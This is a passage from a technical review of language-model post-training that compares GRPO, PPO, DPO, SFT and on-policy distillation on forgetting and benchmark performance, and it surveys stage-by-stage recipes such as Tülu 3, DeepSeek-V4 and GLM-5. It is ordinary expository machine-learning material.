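| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE without a baseline learned less than those trained with GRPO on most tasks, but forgot similarly little. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, while fine-tuning on answers that the policy generated at the start of each epoch caused little or none. Avoiding severe forgetting therefore doesn't require data from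 exactly the current policy, so developers may be able to generate responses in large batches.

Chen and colleagues disagree with part of the explanation because, in their experiments, the KL divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting. Both studies support using on-policy data, but the evidence for the proposed law is weaker.

### Limits of RL's razor

A training method that reduces forgetting may not prevent it entirely. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy because they used old datasets that might have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks one after another, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

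| Method | On each task, just after learning it | On all five tasks at the end | On 11 general tests at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 34.5 | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Models trained with GRPO lost 11 points on tasks they had already learned, and those trained with GSPO lost 14, compared with 22 for fine-tuning. The order matches the earlier studies, but the losses are substantial. This may be because unfamiliar tasks require larger changes to the policy, so even the solution closest to the starting policy differs greatly from it.

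A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this, because GRPO measures it on prompts from the new task. Luo and colleagues show that what counts is the divergence on old prompts. If an old task's reward ranges from 0 to 1, the average reward can't fall by more than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one over whole responses to the old task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 limits the fall to 10 percentage points. Their method, continual policy optimisation (CPO), needs no old prompts. It identifies the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. Protecting randomly chosen weights hardly helped.

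Other results from 2026 suggest that the freshness of the data matters even when the loss stays the same. In *Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization* (2026), training on tool use lowered the average score on earlier skills from 61.3 to 54.8 with standard GRPO and to 57.6 with a strictly on-policy version. However, GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning can be small. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained on programming averaged 41.8 on other tests with GRPO and 41.4 with fine-tuning on answers from a version of the same model.

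It is less clear how much forgetting DPO causes. The SimPO result suggests that offline preference training causes as much forgetting as fine-tuning, but SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. *CapTrack* (2026) compares DPO and GRPO more directly on legal text. In preliminary tests, GRPO lost about 4% on average, about the same as DPO, with the largest drops in following instructions and keeping to a required format. *CapTrack* attributes the stability of both methods, compared with fine-tuning, to regularisation towards a reference policy. That explanation conflicts with the finding that GRPO causes little forgetting even without a KL penalty, although DPO and GRPO could be stable for different reasons.

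Developers can also protect existing skills by mixing in data from earlier training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, no preference method changed the average on six general benchmarks by more than the measurement error, but half of the training data was general preference pairs. The paper doesn't separate the effect of these pairs from that of the loss.

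## Which methods win controlled comparisons, and why?

Well-tuned PPO and GRPO usually beat offline DPO when the methods start from the same model. The lead ranges from less than a point across general benchmarks to more than 20 points on some coding tasks. Data or settings can matter more than the method. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but each fits only some of the results.

### PPO against DPO in 2024

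In early 2024, DPO often produced the best academic benchmark results, although ChatGPT and Claude had been built with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that researchers were running PPO badly. They trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue and safety preferences, and Code Llama 34B on programming problems from APPS and CodeContests.

| Test | SFT model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
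|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Safety data, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data, helpfulness score | −2.1 | −2.9 | −3.0 | +1.7 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer above DPO's in 42% of comparisons and below it in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was much larger on code, where PPO used test results directly as rewards while DPO learned from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. On CodeContests, the DPO-trained model wrote meaningless code, perhaps an extreme case of likelihood displacement.

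PPO's settings mattered more than the choice between PPO and iterative DPO. With a batch size of 64, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. Testing only the first setting would have led to the conclusion that DPO was better. On Code Llama 7B, even the tuned version of PPO scored 29.4%, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%.

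*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also from 2024, found a much smaller difference on general tasks. The study trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods. PPO had the higher average over 11 benchmarks whichever dataset was used, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness.

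PPO's safety gain came from a single dataset of votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was 0.2 points ahead on average. The choice of data had a much larger effect than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

PPO can train on unlabelled prompts, which helped most when the prompts matched the test. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, PPO raised Tülu 2's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. With general prompts, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one raised the overall average by only 0.6 points.

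### One loss, two sources of data

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The offline policy learned from stored response pairs, while the online policy learned from pairs it had just generated. A preference model trained on the stored pairs labelled the new ones, so online training used no additional human labels.

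The study compared policies trained online and offline at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, using a separate preference model as the judge. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summaries and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain this advantage, because the online runs used one fixed set of hyperparameters while the offline results came from a search over many. But the study didn't equalize compute, and online training used more.

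Tang and colleagues then tested several possible causes of the gap. Neither the variety of the offline data nor the quality of its responses explained it convincingly. The gap also remained with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't compare responses in pairs. Offline training did improve when a model close to the starting policy wrote the dataset.

The offline policies were also better than the online ones at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. This is another sign that accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to response quality.

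### OXRL: many methods on one arithmetic test

Li's OXRL study from March 2026 covers more methods, with about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. All the main runs trained on GSM8K problems with the same code, optimiser and learning rate. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, the preference methods used pairs generated by the models, and SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, used four new solutions per problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

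| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points and SFT by 3.6, but took about six times as long as SFT. At 0.5 billion, it scored slightly below both. Li suggests the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each model's success rate during training had matched its test score before training, 58% of the smaller model's groups of four solutions would have contained both correct and incorrect ones, compared with 77% of the larger model's.

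Among offline methods, SimPO went from worst to best as the models grew. The study has no online results at 3 or 7 billion parameters. Much of the reversal seems to come from answer formatting, because the scores in the table require a particular format. Under a more flexible scoring rule, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and SFT's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. Formatting also explains the low scores at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model gets 62.9% under the flexible rule.

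In a separate test at 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained 20 DPO variants (including DPO itself) five times each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO came closest, scoring 4.1 points higher. Because the test couldn't confirm a difference that large, it doesn't show that the variants are equally good, and Li's estimate that the choice of loss is worth about one point is too precise. A software bug also gave runs with different random seeds the same data order, and 12 of the variants ended with identical losses in all five runs. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, and the methods ranked in the same order.

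SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Its settings may partly explain this. With β = 0.1 and a required margin of 0.5, the average log-probability per token has to be 5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which makes each token about 150 times as likely on average. Training therefore keeps widening the gap long after the policy has learned the preference.

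Differences among online methods were even larger. At 1.5 billion parameters, GSPO scored 39.6% and CISPO scored 5.2%. The CISPO runs clipped most of their updates and produced invalid KL values. This suggests a problem with the implementation or settings, since MiniMax has trained large models with a version of CISPO.

On other tests, the differences almost disappeared. Five 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained with a different method, scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and their averages on three general tests were within 0.5 points of one another. But these models had trained only on GSM8K, so the tests measure how well that training transfers. They don't show that the methods would perform equally well if the models trained directly on harder problems.

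OXRL has one author and covers one model family. Its evidence for online training is an advantage on one arithmetic test at one model size.

### Aletheia: removing GRPO's parts

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to judge code without running it. In each task, the model has to identify the only one of two to five programs that passes all its tests. Random guessing would be right 32.1% of the time.

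The researchers started with GRPO and removed one part at a time, keeping the number of weight updates the same. The table below shows scores averaged over four test sets. RAFT trains only on the model's correct answers, and batched GRPO makes several updates before the model generates new answers.

| Method | Part removed | 1.5 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 44.4% | 80.5% |
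| Batched GRPO | Fully up-to-date samples | 39.0% | 75.3% |
| DPO | Online samples | 21.1% | 73.9% |
| RAFT | Learning from wrong answers | 32.3% | About 68% |
| GRPO on an ordinary instruct model | Long reasoning | 35.4% | 54.3% |

GRPO's lead over DPO shrank from 23.3 to 6.7 points as the models grew, while long reasoning became more important. At 14 billion parameters, DPO used about a fifth as much compute per training step, even including creating its preference pairs. It also matched GRPO (67.6% to 66.8%) on the hardest comparisons, where the wrong programs passed 70–90% of their tests.

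DPO's very low score at 1.5 billion parameters is partly a formatting failure, as in OXRL. Only 43% of the model's responses contained an answer the test could read. About half of those answers were correct, so the model could judge code better than its overall score implies. The large gap at this size therefore reflects DPO's stability in small models more than what they learned from the data.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran each setting only once. Switching from GRPO to DPO changes the loss as well as the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate online sampling as cleanly as the IPO experiments do. The results also may not carry over to models that write code.

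The effect of model size on the online advantage varied across studies. In OXRL, the advantage appeared at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 0.5 billion. In *Aletheia*, it shrank as models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments, larger policies didn't remove it. Formatting failures, different tasks and different starting models could all contribute to this variation, so none of these trends can safely be used to predict results with much larger models.

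### Is coverage the reason?

One explanation is that the preference data don't cover all the responses the policy might produce, such as the bad joke in the earlier email example. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses preference training in terms of this coverage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the result that online DPO needs less complete coverage than offline DPO.

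Xu and colleagues offer a proof that PPO's possible solutions are a strict subset of DPO's. In their example, the reference model writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third. DPO can reach its lowest loss with a policy that writes the third response 90% of the time, while the KL penalty prevents PPO from writing it at all.

The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which DPO's derivation excludes and real language models don't produce. If the probability is positive, the policy that writes the third response is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the data equally well. PPO could therefore reach that policy too, if its reward model overrated the unseen response. In practice, the comparison depends on which network generalizes worse to unseen responses. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised one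 unseen response from 11% to 23%, while PPO kept such responses rare even though its reward model overrated some of them.

If coverage is the problem, DPO should improve when its data and reference model match, as it did in Xu and colleagues' safety experiments. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, the trained model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the policy's own responses, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. Tang and colleagues found that data close to the starting policy helped, which is also consistent with this explanation.

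Other results don't fit so well. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 95.8%. This reduced coverage, so conflicting labels must have been part of the problem. Iterative DPO also remained much less helpful than PPO, and on APPS it fell below the SFT model even though most of its programs came from the model itself. (Where the model had found no correct solution, the researchers used one from the dataset.)

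### Is checking easier than writing?

With a verifier, new samples help because checking each one adds information. This could explain PPO's lead on code and part of the advantage of online methods in OXRL and *Aletheia*.

The advantage is harder to explain with a reward model, because scoring new responses adds no human judgement beyond the preference pairs, which DPO also uses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training is perfect. This holds regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which responses they cover.

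They argue that the gap arises in practice because judging a response is often easier than writing one. A few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn that a good email offers an apology and a new date, but not to learn how to write every such email. The two-stage pipeline first learns the simple rule, then searches for a policy that satisfies it. DPO searches directly among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but don't correspond to any simple rule.

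Swamy and colleagues say this argument holds even though reward models are usually about as large as the policy, because a simple rule can be easier to learn even when the network could represent a complicated one.

They tested the explanation by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss both online and offline so that the optimiser couldn't cause the difference. They report evidence that none of three alternatives fully explains the difference: better regularisation towards the reference model, a computational benefit from sampling, and a reward model's ability to use more varied data. They found the least evidence against their own explanation, but several causes may contribute.

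The theory predicts that the online advantage shrinks when checking an answer is as hard as writing it. This fits PPO's strong results on code, where running tests is much easier than solving the problem. But it doesn't explain why SGRPO failed to beat DPO at 0.5 billion parameters, where checking was just as easy but would help little if the policy rarely wrote a correct answer.

### Which network is too limited?

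Shi and colleagues argue from theory that, with unlimited data and perfect training, which method wins depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent what it needs to learn.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

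Suppose a standard email reply has a true reward of 0, and three more elaborate replies have rewards of 6, −2 and −2. The policy is too limited to tell the elaborate replies apart, so it can only raise or lower the probability of all three together. Their average reward is 0.67, so a policy trained with an accurate reward model will favour them. But when labellers compare the standard reply with each of the others equally often, they prefer the standard one 59% of the time. DPO therefore makes the elaborate replies less likely, because a comparison shows which reply won but gives little information about the size of a very large margin. Online DPO makes the same mistake here, because the policy still writes the three replies equally often.

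Now suppose the policy can tell the replies apart but the reward model can't. The reward model gives all three elaborate replies the same low score, and PPO learns to avoid them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it can learn to favour the one good reply.

If neither the policy nor the reward model is good enough but both have the same limits, offline DPO and RLHF tie, and online DPO can beat both. Shi and colleagues tested several of these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), freezing some layers of the policy or the reward model to weaken it, and the results matched the theory. This evidence is direct, but it comes from one small, old model.

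Their second argument is that DPO may need more data. A reward might depend on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. DPO has to learn token probabilities that also reflect how the reference model would continue the text, so a simple reward can become a complicated target. With $n$ preference pairs, the errors in the estimated reward are roughly

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{for a reward model},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{for DPO}$$

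With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

The proof covers only two-token responses, and the reward model must limit the number of features directly. For a more practical method, the guaranteed error is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million pairs in this example. At that point the practical method's guarantee is about 0.008 and DPO's lower limit is 0.001, so the theory doesn't prove that the practical method is better. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, however, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

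Shi and colleagues also use their theory to interpret earlier studies. They say PPO's success on code fits the case of an accurate reward and a limited policy, and they attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model based on GPT-2 Large. These readings are plausible, but none of the studies measured which network was the limiting one. Poorly chosen PPO settings could also produce a win for DPO, as the 18.0% score on APPS shows.

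The theory also links a better reward model to a better policy, but the evidence is mixed. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6.

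## What do developers use in practice?

Developers mostly use these methods in sequence, so one model may go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO. Several training recipes published in 2026 also include on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token the student model generates.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in stages. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code, along with the model from every stage, so outsiders can see what each stage added.

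The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 940,000 prompts. The second was DPO on about 354,000 preference pairs. The SFT model and other language models generated the responses, and GPT-4o judged most of them. The team used length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. A log-ratio of +2 over 100 tokens becomes 0.02, so β has to be much larger than usual, and the team set it to 5. The third stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which used PPO on about 30,000 mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check.

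| Test | 8 billion: SFT | DPO | RLVR | 405 billion: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
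| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO had its largest effect on chat, which fits the common view that it mainly improves style, but it also raised the smaller model's MATH score by 10.5 points, compared with 1.7 from RLVR. At 405 billion parameters, however, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR raised it by 7.4. At 70 billion, DPO raised the average score from 72.6 to 76.2, and RLVR left it unchanged.

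RLVR took a lot of compute for what it added to the smaller model: 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for DPO. The gains on MATH and IFEval may be slightly too high, because the team used those two tests to choose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint.

Safety scores fell after DPO at all three model sizes. Likelihood displacement, which can make refusals less likely, may be the cause, but the scores don't establish it. Two of the six safety tests also check whether the model answers harmless requests.

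### Why Tülu 3 used both DPO and PPO

Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for the preference stage mainly because it needed less compute. To compare the two methods, they trained a reward model on pairs from the DPO dataset, then ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on average and took about 28 hours on two machines instead of 4 hours on one, or 14 times the machine time. They didn't tune the reward model and thought more tuning could improve PPO, so the comparison is better evidence about compute than about quality.

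An earlier test on UltraFeedback shows how much tuning can matter. Starting from an SFT model that scored 55.7, length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3 across six settings. PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 in two settings, and ordinary DPO scored 55.2 in the only one tried. Length-normalised DPO had the best result, but it was also tried in the most settings.

For checkable tasks, the team used PPO with only the verifier's scores as the reward. Adding the reward model's scores made the results noisier and generally worse. But starting the critic from the reward model worked better than starting it from the DPO-trained model.

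### Recipes from 2026

A model that has to solve problems, write code and hold conversations needs several kinds of reward, and developers combine them in different ways.

One way to combine verifiable and preference rewards is to train on them in sequence. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, orders its reinforcement learning stages by how easily the policy can exploit the reward, starting with reasoning and coding and ending with RLHF on a preference reward. Tülu 3 used the opposite order, with preferences before verifiable rewards. The Rufus-Air developers say their order worked but don't claim it is the best one. *GLM-5* (2026) also describes a sequence of stages, but warns that each new stage can erode skills from earlier ones, so the model's training ends with distillation from its own earlier checkpoints.

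Another way is to train a separate specialist for each field and merge the specialists at the end. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) all describe doing this through on-policy distillation. Meta's Muse Glimmer uses distillation earlier, before a single reinforcement learning phase with several kinds of reward, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026).

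| Report | Order of stages | Source of feedback | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tülu 3* | SFT, DPO, RLVR | AI judge, then verifiers | Length-normalised DPO, then PPO |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Specialists, then distillation | Rewards for each field, then teachers | Policy gradient for distillation |
| *GLM-5* | SFT, reasoning RL, general RL, distillation | Task rewards, then earlier checkpoints | GRPO, with teacher scores in the last stage |
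| *DeepSeek-V4* | SFT and RL for each specialist, then distillation | Verifiers and a rubric-guided judge, then teachers | GRPO, then a KL loss |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Twelve specialists, then distillation | Teachers in the last stage | KL loss in the last stage |
| *Rufus-Air* | Reasoning and coding RL early, RLHF last | Outcome rewards, then a preference reward | Group-based policy gradient |
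| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | SFT, distillation, RL | Teacher, then reward models, verifiers and task success | Not named in the outline of stages |

DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. DeepSeek replaced that stage with distillation in V4 because mixing rewards often makes the combined model worse, as does averaging the specialists' weights. Having separate specialists also lets DeepSeek train for different amounts of reasoning, and each of V4's three reasoning modes had its own length penalty and context limit during reinforcement learning.

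DeepSeek uses rules or tests as rewards where a program can check the answer. For other tasks, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, with the policy itself, which judges responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this method needs few human labels and gives robust scores, but its description doesn't compare the policy with a separate judge. A policy that judges its own work may overlook the same errors it makes when writing.

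The DeepSeek-V4 and Muse Glimmer recipes have no DPO stage. Both use reinforcement learning for tasks without a checkable answer, so Tülu 3's split between DPO and reinforcement learning is not a general rule.

### How on-policy distillation works

In ordinary distillation, a student model trains on text that a teacher wrote, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response. The teacher then reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss for $N$ teachers as

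$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The intention is that the student learns from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and from the coding specialist on programs.

A cheaper version looks only at the token that the student actually chose and uses a log-ratio as its advantage:

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

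If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.6 and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.1. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as GRPO with one line changed, because this log-ratio replaces the group-relative advantage. The method doesn't need a group average, so the GLM-5 team generated only one response per prompt in this stage.

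On-policy distillation is therefore an online method without a critic, and its final stage needs no reward model. Its loss is the KL penalty from the usual RLHF objective, with a teacher in place of the reference model and no reward. The reward still has an indirect effect if the teacher learned from one. Suppose the teacher and the student both started from the same reference model. The advantage then splits into two parts:

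$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}}{\pi_\theta}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

The first part is the teacher's implicit reward, as in DPO, up to the factor β. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

This method is attractive because a 1,000-token response receives 1,000 scores instead of one. But each score measures how likely the teacher was to write that token, not whether the token helped. If the teacher would make the same mistake, the student gets no correction. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 adds a reward for the final outcome so that the student can surpass its teachers. It also includes a frozen copy of the student among the teachers to limit drift.

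### One token or the whole vocabulary?

Scoring only the sampled token gives an estimate of the KL divergence that is right on average but noisy. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.40, but the estimate from a single token would be 1.10, −0.85 or 0, depending on which token is sampled.

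DeepSeek reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Storing all these probabilities for more than ten teachers and a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the probabilities as needed during training.

*MOPD* (2026), which tests the method used for MiMo-V2-Flash, found less need for this. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the student and teachers of the same origin, training was smooth, and the sampled version performed about as well as a version that used only the most likely tokens. With a larger outside model as the teacher, training became unstable under both versions, and the one using the most likely tokens collapsed after about 18 steps.

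The teacher's similarity to the student may therefore matter more than the exact form of the loss. The results don't rule out DeepSeek's explanation, because DeepSeek trained a much larger model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that ignoring the alternatives to the chosen token may do more harm when many specialists have to fit into one model.

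### The return of the critic

Critics are back in use in at least one large production recipe. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* notes that open developers had largely abandoned them after DeepSeek-R1's success with GRPO. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its critic-based method, SAO, was part of the agent training for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

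SAO generates one rollout per prompt and trains on each rollout as soon as it ends. Because it has no group of rollouts to average, it depends on a good critic. SAO trains the critic on a large dataset before reinforcement learning starts, then updates it twice for every policy update. The critic's attention layers stay frozen because training them was unstable. In agent transcripts, SAO skips tool outputs when it computes advantages, because the policy didn't write them.

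Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests and on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

Most of the gain over ordinary GRPO in mathematics came from the clipping rule, which ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since sampling. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Comparing the last two rows is the fairer test of the critic and single rollouts, and there the lead is 3 to 4 points. All runs used batches of 128 rollouts, and critics also did better at that size in the Scale AI experiments. The lead might be smaller with larger batches.

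A much smaller model also uses a critic. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes training a critic for 501 updates before using it in the model's third reinforcement learning run to reduce noise in the policy gradient.

### What developers don't publish

Releasing a model's weights doesn't make its recipe reproducible. SAO depends on a pretrained critic that isn't public, according to *Li²SAO* (2026). A reproduction without this critic did better than GRPO on agent tasks but worse on single-turn reasoning. DeepSeek names the stages of V4's post-training but doesn't give the dataset sizes or the teachers' weights. The Rufus-Air developers didn't run the same tests after every stage, so their results don't show how much each stage contributed.

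OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their current models for anyone to classify them by training method. OpenAI's detailed account of InstructGPT and Anthropic's of Constitutional AI both date from 2022, and neither shows what the companies do now. Lambert and colleagues had already found in November 2024 that no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena. Most published recipes come from developers of open models, so they can't show how common DPO, GRPO or critics are among the leading closed models.
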